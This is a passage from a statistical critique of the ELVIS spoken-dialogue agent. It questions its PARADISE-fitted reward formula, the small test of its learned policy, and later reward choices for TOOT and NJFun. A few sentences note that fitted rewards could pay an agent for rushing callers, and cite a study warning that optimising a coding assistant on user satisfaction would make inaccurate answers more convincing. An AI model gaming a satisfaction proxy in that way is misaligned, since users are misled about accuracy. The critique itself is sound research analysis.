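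The test calls went worse than the training calls by several measures. They took almost a minute longer than the overall average, callers needed more turns and asked for help more often, and ELVIS recognised slightly less of what they said. The drop in recognition was larger when compared with other system-initiative calls, from .88 to .81. Walker does not explain why. The six callers may have had voices that were harder to recognise, or their frequent interruptions may have caused recognition errors.

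Reported success rose from .85 in training to .94 in the test, but the test rate comes from 18 calls, with callers reporting success after 17. At the training rate, about 15 would have reported success, and chance alone would produce 17 or more in about 22% of samples this size. Walker gives no kappa for the test, so it is unclear whether callers had the right times, rooms and phone numbers.

The frequent interruptions may be a good sign, since Walker and colleagues took the interns' rising barge-ins as evidence of growing confidence. The six test callers averaged slightly more barge-ins over all three calls than the system-initiative interns had on their third call. The strategies do not seem to explain why the test callers interrupted so often, since students who used the same combination of strategies interrupted only 2.7 times per call.

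### Did the formula predict the gain?

The formula predicts satisfaction in standard deviations, so the gain of 4.2 points has to be in the same unit. Walker doesn't report the standard deviation of the satisfaction scores, but the F value makes an estimate possible. With two groups, the square root of F is the difference between their averages divided by its standard error. Treating every call as a separate observation gives

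$$\text{gain} = \sqrt{F}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}} = 2.02\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{219}+\frac{1}{18}} \approx 0.49$$

standard deviations, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of training and test calls.

Walker appears to have compared people rather than individual calls. An F of 4.07 gives the reported p of .047 with one average for each of 79 people, but .045 with 237 separate calls. With groups of 73 and 6 people, the equation gives a gain of .86 standard deviations of the callers' averages. Relative to the spread of individual calls, the gain is between .49 and .86 standard deviations, depending on how similar each person's three ratings were.

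The estimate below uses the weights of the 2000 formula to calculate how much of this to expect from the measured changes. The standard deviations, two of which are invented, are the same as in the example of Ana and Ben.

| Measure | Change from all training calls | Predicted effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success | +.09 | .27 × .09 / .36 = +.07 |
| Recognition score | −.01 | −.54 × .01 / .15 = −.04 |
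| Barge-in share | +.12 | −.09 × .12 / .15 = −.07 |
| Rejection share | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −.04 |

The formula therefore predicts practically no change. The rise in reported success, counted alone, would account for at most a seventh of the gain. The 1998 formula, which includes call length, predicts a change of about −.05 under the same assumptions. If the comparison is only with the system-initiative training calls, the 2000 formula predicts a fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation, mostly because recognition was poorer.

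ELVIS had learned to maximise the formula's score, and in the two earlier analyses system initiative had a utility of about .25, on a scale where an average call scores zero. The test result is awkward for the method because the callers' ratings rose but the score apparently did not. Walker compares the ratings and the separate measures but doesn't report the test calls' average score, which would have shown directly whether it rose.

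The gap between prediction and rating could be due to chance, but a gap this large would be unlikely. The formula's errors for single calls have a standard deviation of about .78, so their average over the test should have a standard error of between .18 and .32, again depending on how similar each person's calls were. The actual gap is between .53 and .90, nearly three standard errors in either case. This calculation assumes that the six callers came from the same population as the training callers, and the gap may well have arisen because they did not.

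Several differences between the groups could have raised the test callers' ratings without affecting the formula. The students used a different version of ELVIS on each of their main calls, while the test callers used the same one three times and could get used to it. Singh and colleagues point out the same difference between training and test in their work on NJFun. Walker doesn't say how the six test callers were recruited. Fromer thanks "miscellaneous friends" among the participants in the earlier experiments, and if the test callers knew the researchers, they might have rated the system generously.

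The strategies could also have pleased callers in ways the formula doesn't measure, but this cannot explain why the test callers were happier than the students who had the same strategies.

### How good was the comparison?

About a third of the training calls used mixed initiative, which lowered the average that the learned policy had to beat in the test. Walker claims that the learned policy performed better than the exploratory one used in training, and the training mixture is the right baseline for that claim, though a low one. A designer in the late 1990s could have chosen system initiative without any learning, and Walker cites earlier research that recommended it for the speech recognisers of the time.

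Against system-initiative training calls, the lead shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.8. The F value implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, so this smaller difference would probably not be significant (p would be between .15 and .2). Against the students who used the tested combination, the lead is only about 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

About 1.5 points of the 4.2-point gain cannot come from the choice of strategies, because both groups of callers in that comparison had the same ones. The other 2.7 points could reflect better strategies, but the students' tutorial, which also raised the average for the tested combination, may account for some of them.

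Nobody used the exploratory version while the six test callers were using the learned one. Randomly assigning new callers to the two versions would have resolved most of these doubts, because any change in recruitment, preparation or the condition of the system would have affected both groups alike.

### What six people can settle

Three calls from one person provide less information than single calls from three people, because someone who rates one call generously will probably rate the others generously too. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may refer to the same passage. If the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. The 18 test calls therefore provide as much information as between six and 18 independent calls.

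Averaging each person's calls, as Walker seems to have done, deals with this problem but leaves only six observations in the test group. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formulas for uncertainty are unreliable for small data sets, even after a correction for grouping. In Walker's test, the estimate of how much people vary came almost entirely from the 73 training callers. If the six test callers varied more than the training callers did, the true p-value would be higher.

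Even if the reported statistics are correct, the size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 8.3 points. The result is also close to the conventional threshold for significance. Taking one or two points off the total of all 18 surveys would have raised p to .05, and one caller could have done that by choosing "often" instead of "almost always" on one or two questions.

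Significant results from a test this small also tend to exaggerate the effect. With a standard error of 2.1 points, only a gain of more than about 4.1 points could reach significance. If the true gain was 2.7 points, the test had about a one in four chance of detecting it, and any significant result would have overstated it. In 1997, with six callers per initiative style, Walker and colleagues likewise missed the difference in total satisfaction that they later found with 18 interns per style.

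Walker replies that the aim was to show feasibility, and that a conventional experiment could have compared such a small number of strategies. Singh and colleagues, a group that included Walker, later made the second point about ELVIS too. This is a fair defence, since the project produced a working agent that new callers rated highly. But showing that learning is feasible is not the same as showing that it improved satisfaction, and a conventional experiment would have tested that better. With the spread implied by Walker's F value, about 22 people per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.2 points. That is 44 people in total, far fewer than the 73 who made the training calls. Detecting a gain of 2.8 points would have taken about 50 per version, or 100 in total, which is more than took part in Walker's training and test together. For the later test of NJFun,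 the researchers recruited 21 new callers and balanced them against the 54 training callers for gender, first language and experience with spoken dialogue systems.

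## What did the method assume about users?

The method assumed that callers were alike in several ways. It added up their answers as if all nine questions measured one thing, fitted one set of weights to everybody, and assumed that those weights would still hold after ELVIS changed its behaviour. Researchers later tested many of these assumptions, mostly on other systems. They found that fitted formulas predict the average rating of a group of calls fairly well, but badly predict the ratings of people who weren't in the data used to fit them. They also found that the weights often change when the system does.

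### Nine answers, one total

A point lost because the voice was hard to follow counts the same in the total satisfaction score as one lost because the caller couldn't find a message. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), Hajdinjak and Mihelič repeat Hone and Graham's objection from 2000 that the questions were based on neither theory nor sound empirical research, and that the sum of the answers means nothing without evidence that the questions all measure the same thing.

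The question about the voice seems the easiest to criticize, because the answers varied with the choice of strategy even though every version of ELVIS used the same kind of synthetic speech. In the 1997 trial, mixed-initiative callers found ELVIS harder to understand (F = 4.30, p < .05). Walker and colleagues suggest that the longer help and timeout messages caused this. If so, the question detected a real drawback of mixed initiative, though not the one it was written to measure. Callers who were having trouble may also have given lower ratings on every question, in which case the total counts one bad experience several times.

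The question about being understood covers the same thing that the recognition score measures. Suppose that the nine answers vary equally and independently, and that recognition correlates at .8 with the answer about being understood and not at all with the other eight. Recognition would then correlate with the total at .8 / √9, or about .27, which is half its weight of .54 in the 2000 formula. The overlap could therefore account for a good part of that weight, but probably not all of it.

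Hajdinjak and Mihelič tested how much the choice of questions matters. They ran two Wizard-of-Oz studies of a telephone weather service, with 76 and 68 users, and asked the users eight of the nine ELVIS questions. In the first study, the measures explained less than 10% of the variation in answers about whether people would use the service again. The same was true in the second study for answers about pace and about knowing what to say. They recommend adding up only the answers to questions about the part of the system under study. For the dialogue manager, they chose the questions about being understood, ease of finding information, speed of response and working as expected.

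With this shorter total, R-squared rose from 26% to 46% in the second study but hardly changed in the first (58% and 59%). The rise is less impressive than it looks because they picked those four questions partly for being easy to predict. Still, different totals produced different formulas from the same calls, so a program could have learned different things depending on which formula it learned from.

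### One set of weights for every caller

People can rate more or less generously and still care about the same things. If Ana gives every call three points more than Ben would, the formula mispredicts both their ratings, but a strategy that pleases one will please the other. The problem is more serious if users want different things.

Suppose that new callers have a weight of .7 on recognition and −.1 on call length, and that regular callers have weights of .3 and −.5. A strategy that shortens calls by one standard deviation but lowers recognition by half of one would reduce new callers' satisfaction by .25 and raise regular callers' by .35. With equal numbers of each, average satisfaction rises by .05, and a formula with the average weights (.5 and −.3) predicts the same rise. So shared weights can work for a designer who wants the best single policy for the same mix of callers. If four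 in five callers are new, however, the strategy lowers average satisfaction by .13, while the old formula still predicts a rise of .05. A designer also can't use that formula to choose a different strategy for each group.

Walker's cross-validation held out calls but not people, so it did not test the formula on new users. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, ran that test on two German systems. INSPIRE controlled household devices by voice (28 users, 84 dialogues), and BoRIS gave out restaurant information (40 users, 197 dialogues). They predicted each user's ratings of overall quality with a formula fitted only to the other users' data.

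| System | R-squared, same people | R-squared, new people |
|---|---|---|
| INSPIRE | .58 | .20 |
| BoRIS | .47 | .24 |

Some of this drop probably comes from overfitting, because there were very many measures to choose from and few dialogues. Walker's formula, with four measures and about 200 calls, might have had a smaller drop. But the held-out R-squared of 38% for ELVIS was very likely higher than it would have been for new callers.

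Engelbrecht and Möller also give the best reply to complaints about low R-squared. Researchers run usability tests to compare average ratings, not to learn what one person thought of one call, and averaging removes much of the variation that the formula fails to predict. When Engelbrecht and Möller averaged the predictions for each version of a system, the results resembled the real averages, even for users whose ratings had not been used to fit the formula. In both experiments, the predicted averages led to the same conclusion as the real ones about how much recognition accuracy users needed. The formulas also reproduced the steep fall in ratings when BoRIS switched from recorded human speech to a synthetic voice.

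This reply also helps ELVIS, whose learning algorithm worked with averages too, but mainly where differences are large, as they were between system and mixed initiative. The formulas did worse on small differences. They missed the difference between the recorded speakers and exaggerated the effect of confirmation style. Users' actual ratings barely differed between explicit and implicit confirmation (F = 0.02, p = .89), but the predictions for new people came close to a significant difference (F = 3.10, p = .08). Confirmation style is much like ELVIS's choices between ways of reading and summarising, and for choices of this kind a formula can apparently suggest a preference that users do not have.

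Other studies give more direct signs that people differ. Wolters, Gödde and colleagues had data from 25 people who rated a dialogue after every turn, and a clustering analysis divided them into positive and critical users. The two groups may differ only in how generously they rate. Möller (2005), in *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems*, found that applying a model to a different group of users significantly affected its predictions. The assumption persisted after the telephone agents. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, complain that current methods, which predict overall satisfaction from ratings of single turns, still treat all users as perceiving satisfaction similarly.

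### Straight lines and simple sums

Linear regression gives each measure a constant effect. If an extra minute lowers predicted satisfaction by .1, it does so whether the call has lasted two minutes or ten. In ELVIS data, however, researchers found that satisfaction was highest for calls of medium length and lower for very short and very long ones.

A straight line cannot represent satisfaction that is highest for calls of moderate length. Suppose that calls of two, five and eight minutes have average satisfaction scores of 20, 30 and 20. The best line through these points is flat, so the regression would drop length from the formula even though it changes satisfaction by ten points. If the data include only the five- and eight-minute calls, the line slopes downward and predicts a score of 40 for a two-minute call, twice the actual average. An agent trained with that formula would be rewarded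 for rushing callers. The perceived completion term reduces this risk somewhat, because callers have often given up when a call is very short. The 2000 formula omits length, so it could not directly reward shorter calls.

The effect of recognition accuracy on ratings also seems to be nonlinear. In the INSPIRE experiment, ratings fell rapidly once the share of correctly recognised words dropped below 73%, and changed less above that. In the BoRIS experiment, improvements beyond 80% no longer raised ratings. ELVIS's recognition score counts concepts, not words, so its figures aren't directly comparable. But if its callers responded similarly, a linear formula would give too little credit for improving recognition in a poor call and too much for improving it in a good one. The difference between .72 and .88 for the two initiative styles would still matter, but the difference between .83 and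 .88 for two of the students' versions might matter less than the formula implies.

The linear formulas of Engelbrecht and Möller nevertheless reproduced these bends fairly well. They used many measures of what happened in the dialogue rather than target word accuracy alone, and some of these may have worsened steeply once recognition became poor. A sum of such measures can follow a curve even though each has a straight-line effect.

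The formula also adds its terms, so a long call lowers predicted satisfaction by the same amount whether or not the system understands the caller. Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller, in *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts* (2010), cite an earlier study in which the number of understanding errors changed which aspects of the system determined users' ratings. The wording of a summary may matter a good deal to someone whose call is going smoothly but not to someone the system keeps misunderstanding, in which case a single weight on the summary would be too low for the first caller and too high for the second.

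The reward formula in reinforcement learning doesn't have to be linear, because the algorithm needs only a number for each finished call, and any kind of model can produce one. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Performance*, compared linear models with tree-based ones, which sort calls into groups by a series of questions about their measures. A tree can represent a threshold, or a measure that matters only in failed calls. But it also splits the data into smaller and smaller groups, which is a drawback with a few hundred calls.

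Overlapping measures make the weights unstable, so Hajdinjak and Mihelič give the rule that no two predictors should have a correlation above .7 or below -.7. Such pairs were not always obvious in their own data, where average task time correlated at .7 and .8 with how long the system took to respond. Their rule is meant for cases like Fromer's formula, which has a penalty for elapsed time and a bonus for system turns.

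### Borrowing the weights for another system

ELVIS learned from a formula fitted to its own calls, so its results did not depend on whether the weights suited other systems. The researchers still hoped the formula would generalize, because developers could then train a new agent without first running a survey. Walker replaced raw counts with proportions for this reason.

In *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000) tested models across ELVIS, TOOT (which gave out train times) and ANNIE (which handled voice dialling and messages), and concluded that they generalised well. Engelbrecht and Möller, whose own formulas had R-squared values of .20 and .24 for new users, acknowledge that the 2000 study did better on independent data. They also cite it as an example of the usual result that R-squared stays below .6 even on the calls used for fitting.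 Walker, Kamm and Boland also report good generalisation, across two systems, and call the models a first approximation to a general one.

German researchers had less success. Möller found that changes in the system's configuration also significantly affected prediction. In *A closer look at quality judgments of spoken dialog systems* (2009), Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a common model for different systems and users. A year later, Engelbrecht and colleagues pooled 45 calls to commercial public-transport lines, 200 to BoRIS and 196 to a smart-home system. They tried to predict whether each person had rated a dialogue below, at or above "fair", leaving that person's data out of the fitting.

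With one type of statistical classifier, predictions from the smart-home data alone correlated at .51 with the actual ratings. Predictions from the transport data correlated at −.24, so higher predictions tended to go with lower ratings. The transport data covered only 15 people, and another type of model fitted to the same calls reached .32. Letting several models vote gave correlations of up to .47, which corresponds to an R-squared of about .22. The researchers judged even these combined results too low for practical use, though they thought more data sets might solve the problem.

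The two groups' findings may be compatible. ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE came from the same laboratory and were all telephone services with similar weaknesses in speech recognition. A commercial transport line and a smart-home system that listens across a living room have less in common. Recognition may predict satisfaction well wherever it is the main problem.

A standardised weight of .54 on recognition adds .54 to the score for each standard deviation of improvement. If recognition in ELVIS calls has a standard deviation of .15, an improvement of .05 adds .18. In a more reliable system with a standard deviation of .05, the same improvement would add .54. Anyone who borrows the weights therefore has to decide which system's scale to use. Recalculating the averages for each system also gives every system an average score of zero, so the scores can't be used to compare systems. Hajdinjak and Mihelič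 recommend converting predictions back to survey points, which makes them easier to interpret, but it's still necessary to choose a scale for the measures.

### When the agent changes its behaviour

Even within ELVIS, the weights fitted to exploratory calls had to hold for the learned policy too, which random assignment does not guarantee. The researchers assigned strategies at random within each experiment, so a large enough difference in average ratings between two strategies would be good evidence that the strategies caused it. They could not assign recognition scores or interruptions at random, because these depended on the caller as well as on ELVIS. In the 1997 trial, callers differed significantly in how well ELVIS recognised their speech (F = 2.7, p < .02), how often they were silent long enough to hear a timeout prompt (F = 3.07, p < .01) and how often they interrupted. They also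 differed in their answers to several survey questions.

Perhaps people who feel at ease with machines speak more clearly and also give higher ratings. If this accounts for .20 of the .54 weight on recognition, a strategy that raises everyone's recognition score by one standard deviation would raise satisfaction by only .34, because it does not make callers feel more at ease. Its predicted gain under the formula would still be .54, so it could score higher than a strategy with a real benefit of .45.

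A weight can also change because the same event comes to mean something different. The 2000 formula subtracts points for interruptions, which makes sense if training callers interrupted mostly because they were annoyed. But with Read-First, interrupting is a normal way to skip an unwanted message. The six test callers interrupted far more often than the training callers and gave ELVIS higher ratings.

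The two weather studies come close to a direct test, because the dialogue manager changed between them. In the first, the hidden person interpreted the callers' speech and decided how to respond. In the second, a new program decided how to respond, and the person only interpreted the speech. The table gives the formulas for the total of all eight questions.

| | Person managed the dialogue | Program managed the dialogue |
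|---|---|---|
| Replies that the information was not available | −.69 | – |
| Prompts to choose from data that was available | −.16 | – |
| Checks on something said earlier | – | −.30 |
| Average time per task | – | −.23 |
| Task success (kappa) | – | +.18 |
| R-squared | 58% | 26% |

The formulas share no predictors. In the first study, callers were most annoyed to hear that the service did not have the forecast they wanted. The new program consistently steered callers towards forecasts it did have, after which these replies no longer predicted satisfaction. A formula fitted before the improvement would have kept counting a problem that largely no longer mattered and left out the checking that now bothered people.

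The callers were different people, which may explain some of the change. Hajdinjak and Mihelič also discarded about 10% of the data as outliers, and without this step R-squared was only 44% and 18%. They had a person do the speech understanding because, they argue, recognition errors matter so much to users that they hide the effects of everything else. This removed a source of stability. As long as ELVIS often misheard people, the large weight on recognition was likely to survive a change of strategy, but there was no similar reason to expect the smaller weights to survive.

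One remedy is to collect new surveys and refit the formula after each policy change. But the ELVIS test produced only 18 new surveys from six people, too few to estimate four weights with any confidence.

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied PARADISE in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*. They asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to check whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from US health privacy law. Participants agreed with 91–94% of Copilot's assessments, but the assessments scored only between .20 and .52 against experts' answers, on scales where 1 is perfect. In the satisfaction formula, long responses (−.58) and frequent information-giving (−.49) lowered the score, proactive behaviour (+.42) raised it, and task success dropped out. The researchers warn developers not to optimise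 an agent against this formula, because that would produce a system "whose inaccurate responses are more convincing".

The weights themselves are unreliable because the study began with 21 candidate predictors and only 32 dialogues. On average, 21 columns of random numbers would account for about 68% of the variation in 32 ratings, and the fullest models accounted for 73%. ELVIS had much less of this problem, since Walker's 15 or so candidates and 197 calls would give about 8% by chance. The warning doesn't depend on the exact weights, though. If people can't tell whether an answer is right, their ratings, and any formula fitted to them, will contain little information about its accuracy.

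### First-time callers and invented errands

The weights and transition probabilities both came from experimental calls, in which each participant phoned ELVIS three times about somebody else's mail. Either could be wrong for the intended users, who would call for months about their own mail. Walker acknowledges that preferences could shift as people gain experience, so the performance function might change over time.

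The 1997 trial was designed partly to look for such a shift. Walker and colleagues expected mixed initiative to do better with practice, and some measures improved as they expected. Mixed-initiative callers rated how often they knew what they could say on a scale from 1 ("almost never") to 5 ("almost always"). Their ratings rose from 2.33 after the first call to 3.00 after the second and 3.67 after the third. ELVIS's recognition score for their speech was .69 on the first call, .68 on the second and .80 on the third. Callers in both groups usually asked for help on the first task but not afterwards.

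Walker and colleagues report that mixed initiative's score on the fitted formula improved with each task, from −.27 on the first to .125 on the third, and thought it likely to overtake system initiative if the trend continued. But their averages imply that the score fell on the second task. The mean over all three tasks was −.213, so with six callers on each, the second score must have been about −.49. The tasks themselves probably explain the dip, since recognition under system initiative also fell on the second task, from .95 to .82, before returning to .94.

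Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so any improvement by the third task in this trial could reflect an easier task rather than practice. Mixed initiative's score on the third task was still below system initiative's average of .214. In the larger experiment with interns, mixed-initiative calls became much faster by the third call, but satisfaction remained lower than under system initiative. The three calls therefore provide evidence that people learn to use mixed initiative, but not that they come to prefer it.

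These scores also come from one formula fitted to all three tasks together, so they can show changes in the calls but not in callers' priorities. A regular user who has learned which phrases work might well care less about recognition and more about time. To detect such a shift, the researchers would have had to fit separate weights for early and late calls, and 12 people per task were far too few for that.

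The invented mailboxes also limit the results because, as Walker notes, the strategies might not be the best ones for a folder of several hundred messages. At four seconds per message, Summarize-Both would take 24 seconds to describe six messages and more than 13 minutes to describe 200. The 2000 formula has no term for length, so it would not penalise the delay directly.

Callers with real mail would also have more at stake, since an intern who wrote down the wrong room for Kim's meeting did not have to attend it. Experimental callers might therefore forgive errors that would anger someone who depended on the system, or they might resent slow prompts more because they had no use for the information.

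### Would a hand-set reward assume less?

A designer who sets the reward by hand makes most of the same assumptions as PARADISE, without asking any callers about them. Suppose the agent gets 20 points for completing a task and loses one for each turn. This reward also puts everything on one scale, adds its terms and penalizes each turn equally. It assumes that every caller would accept 20 extra turns in exchange for success, and that this will still be true next year.

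This is a strong defence of the fitted formula. Walker makes part of it, arguing that nobody could have predicted which aspects of a dialogue would matter to users or by how much. With a regression, researchers can also discover that they are wrong by checking R-squared, holding out people or systems, fitting a curve, or refitting the weights after a change. Later studies of PARADISE found so many problems because researchers could compare its predictions with ratings. For ELVIS, though, the published checks covered little more than R-squared and held-out calls from mostly familiar people.

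Fitting can also produce a reward that no designer would deliberately set by hand. Because of a pattern in the data, the regression gave the agent points for failing to understand a caller. A designer can also reward something that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether the caller wrote down the right room number, if there is an answer key.

Using each caller's survey total directly as the reward would have avoided some of the assumptions, but it would have required more calls. There would have been no need to estimate weights, assume linear relationships or guess whether old correlations would hold. The method would still have depended on the nine-question total and on first-time callers.

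## Did other rewards lead to other strategies?

From 1999 onwards, Walker and three colleagues at AT&T trained agents on simpler rewards than the fitted formula: the raw survey total, one survey question, callers' own reports of success, and an automatic check of whether the task was done. The ratings again favoured system initiative. The agent trained on the automatic check learned to begin calls with an open-ended question instead, but it was a different agent with a different job, so the reward may not explain the difference.

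### Raw ratings in place of the formula

*Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 1999) described RLDS, a program that calculates a policy from recorded calls. The researcher supplies the recordings, the rewards, and a rule that reduces each moment of a call to a state. RLDS then uses value iteration, as Walker had done, but leaves out states that too few calls reached. The researchers could therefore change the reward or the states and analyse the same calls again.

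The RLDS study used 227 calls to ELVIS and 146 to TOOT, an agent that looked up Amtrak train times. For ELVIS, the final reward was the survey total, with no regression. For TOOT, it was the answer to a single question, whether the caller would use the system again, scored as +1 for "yes", 0 for "maybe" and −1 for "no". Litman and Pan (1999), in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, had fitted a PARADISE formula to TOOT and found that recognition, task success and elapsed time best predicted satisfaction. The RLDS study did not use this formula and took the callers' answers directly.

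System initiative had a higher value than mixed initiative for both agents. The fitted formula had also favoured system initiative for ELVIS, so that preference did not depend on replacing ratings with predictions. This agreement is a check on the formula rather than new evidence about callers, because the ELVIS data came from the same series of experiments. Singh and colleagues also do not report which way of reading or summarising messages had the highest value when the survey total was the reward, and the earlier analyses of ELVIS had differed on those choices.

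The single question about future use was enough to produce a sensible policy for TOOT. The state recorded which of five details TOOT had (the two cities, the date, the hour, and morning or afternoon) and whether the caller had confirmed them all. When TOOT had the cities and the date, the policy asked for the hour, then for morning or afternoon, then confirmed everything and gave the train. The policy mostly avoided the worse options in the recorded calls, such as asking for details that TOOT already had, but in two states it asked for all five details again when TOOT had three or four.

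The value of a state rose steadily with the number of confirmed details, but hardly depended on how many details TOOT had collected. Callers normally confirm a detail only when the agent has heard it correctly, so a high number of confirmed details is also a sign that recognition was working. The researchers got similar results when they counted details with high recogniser scores instead, which suggests that recognition accuracy explains at least part of the rise in value.

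Call length mattered differently for the two agents. TOOT's values fell as a call went on and were also lower after timeouts, requests for help and resets. ELVIS's values were highest after a moderate number of turns at each level of task progress. Because these values are for moments within a call, callers who reached a given point neither very early nor very late tended to give the best final ratings. Unlike a linear formula, RLDS could represent this curve because the state included the number of turns and the reward was the rating itself.

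The researchers then repeated four of the TOOT analyses with perceived task completion as the reward. The results for the policy, confirmation and signs of trouble were much the same, but the link between length and value was weaker. This makes sense because a caller can complete a task in a slow call and still not want to call again. An agent trained on perceived completion would therefore be rewarded less for keeping calls short.

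Singh and colleagues concluded that their results were robust to changes in the reward. That holds for the analyses they repeated, but they did not repeat the comparison of initiative styles or include any ELVIS calls. Both rewards also came from the same callers' answers to the same survey, and nobody tried the resulting policies on new callers.

### NJFun learns from completed tasks

The group then used its method to build NJFun, the guide to activities in New Jersey, and tested it on new callers. NJFun needs three details: the type of activity, the town and the time of day. It can open with "How may I help you?" or by asking the caller to name an activity. When it has to ask again, it asks for a specific detail but can accept either that detail alone or the others as well. Whenever it recognizes a detail, it can move on or ask the caller to confirm it.

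Singh and colleagues call the open question "user initiative" and the specific question that allows a broad range of answers "mixed initiative". So NJFun's user initiative is the closest equivalent of ELVIS's mixed initiative. Unlike ELVIS, NJFun could change its style during a call. Its 62 states recorded the recogniser's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier.

The reward was +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the three details in the caller's instructions, and −1 otherwise. A computer could calculate this from the log, without a survey or a person to mark recordings. But the calculation required the caller's instructions, which a system in ordinary service would not have. In *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (2000), Singh, Kearns and colleagues mention sales figures as another possible reward for commercial systems.

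In training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls, during which NJFun chose at random between its two options. The learned policy starts with the open question and becomes more restrictive if it has to ask again. It mainly confirms details that were recognised with low confidence, but the threshold depends on the detail and on how the call has gone.

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the version with the learned policy. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64% (p = .059). A more lenient measure, which gave partial credit when NJFun left a detail out but got none wrong, rose from 1.72 to 2.18 on a scale from −1 to 3 (p = .029).

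The gain came entirely from later calls. On the first two tasks, completion fell from 66% to 55%, though not significantly. On the last four, it rose from 46% to 69% (p < .001). The researchers suggest that the policy suited experienced callers, who supplied most of the training data. But everyone was told to do the tasks in the same order, so the policy may instead have suited the later tasks.

They also compared the learned policy with five simpler ones, using the training calls in which NJFun's random choices matched each policy.

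| Policy | Matching training calls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 12 | 83% |
| User initiative, always confirm | 11 | 64% |
| Varied initiative | 13 | 46% |
| System initiative, never confirm | 11 | 46% |
| User initiative, never confirm | 15 | 40% |
| System initiative, always confirm | 5 | 20% |

The model's prediction that the learned policy would achieve a completion rate of about 77% was too favourable, because the researchers chose the policy using the same training calls they had used to build the model. New callers achieved 64%, the same rate as for always using user initiative and always confirming, a rule that a designer could have written without any learning. The test therefore shows a probable improvement over random choices, but not over the best simple policy.

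### Completion rose, but ratings did not

NJFun's callers also filled in a survey, which the learning algorithm did not use. The first row of the table runs from −1 to 1 and the others from 1 to 5.

| Callers' rating | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call was good, so-so or bad | .18 | .11 | .42 |
| It was easy to find a place | 3.38 | 3.39 | .98 |
| I knew what I could say | 3.71 | 3.64 | .71 |
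| NJFun understood me | 3.42 | 3.52 | .58 |
| I would use it regularly | 2.87 | 2.72 | .55 |

*Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management* (Litman, Kearns and colleagues) reports a total satisfaction score of 13.38 in training and 13.29 in the test (p = .86). The total matches the sum of the last four rows, apart from rounding.

These results seem to support Walker's view that completing tasks and satisfying callers are different goals. But the test was too small to say much about satisfaction. Suppose that completion had the same weight for NJFun's callers as in Walker's formula for ELVIS, .27. When about half of calls succeed, a yes-or-no measure of success has a standard deviation of .5, so a rise of 12 percentage points should raise satisfaction by only

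$$.27 \times \frac{.12}{.5} \approx .06$$

standard deviations. With 54 people in one group and 21 in the other, the standard error of the difference would be about .26. The p-value of .86 likewise implies that the true change in the total could have been a gain or loss of about one point.

Callers may also not have noticed all of the improvement. If NJFun failed to get the town, it searched the whole state, and the call counted as a failure even if the list it read out included a suitable place. The survey asked callers whether they had completed the task and got the information they needed, but the published results leave out their answers, which would have shown whether callers noticed the gain in the automatic measure.

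The researchers found that fewer people gave very high or very low ratings in the test, but they had no firm explanation. One possibility is that NJFun's random choices during training produced some unusually smooth calls and some unusually awkward ones, while the fixed policy made calls more alike.

### Could ELVIS have learned from completion?

Walker rejected task completion as a reward for ELVIS because callers could finish their tasks with any strategy. Learning would still have produced a policy, since the algorithm chooses the strategy with the highest utility even if the difference is small.

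For each possible reward, the next table gives the initiative style and the version of ELVIS with the highest average. The last column compares the three versions that the MIT students used, using averages from Fromer's thesis. These are simple averages over calls, not learned policies.

| Reward | Better initiative style | Best of the students' versions |
|---|---|---|
| Survey total | System (28.9 against 25.0) | Read-First with Summarize-System (28.86) |
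| Reported completion | System (.87 against .80) | Read-First with Summarize-System (.89) |
| Kappa | Mixed (.83 against .81) | Read-Choice-Prompt with Summarize-Both (.84) |

Using reported task completion as the reward would have led to the same combination of strategies that Walker tested on new callers. If the reward had been an objective check of the answers, every strategy in the combination would have been different, but the margins were too small to be reliable.

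Walker's argument is stronger if it is about how much data learning would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 87% and 80%, Walker and colleagues would have needed about 440 independent calls per initiative style. The interns' 54 calls per style were enough to show a significant difference in satisfaction. Task success also had little room to rise, since kappa was already .9 in the first trial.

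NJFun had much more room to improve task completion, partly because of its design. It asked for each detail at most twice and then went on without it, so a recognition problem could easily make the task fail. An ELVIS caller could keep trying until the right message came up, so recognition problems tended to make calls longer and more annoying without making them fail. A reward based on task completion would have missed most of that harm.

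### When the choice of reward matters

Even very different rewards produce the same policy if they rank the available strategies in each state the same way. They are likely to do so when one strategy is much better in every way that matters to callers, as system initiative probably was in ELVIS. The two completion measures for NJFun also led to similar policies. The policy that the researchers calculated from the lenient measure differed from the one they tested in only a few minor choices.

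Disagreement is more likely when a strategy improves one thing at the expense of another. Suppose that confirming the town raises completion from 60% to 66% but makes the call 15 seconds longer. An agent that learns from completion will confirm. Now score the same choice with the 1998 formula for ELVIS, which has weights of .21 on completion and −.15 on elapsed time, and assume that call length has a standard deviation of 50 seconds and that recognition stays the same. The change in the score is

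$$.21 \times \frac{.06}{.49} - .15 \times \frac{15}{50} \approx .026 - .045 = -.019$$

so an agent that learns from this formula will not confirm. Walker's 2000 formula has no term for length, so an agent that learned from that one would confirm after all. Litman and Pan used similar reasoning for TOOT. They predicted that implicit confirmation would do better than explicit confirmation, because they expected recognition and task success to stay the same and calls to become shorter.

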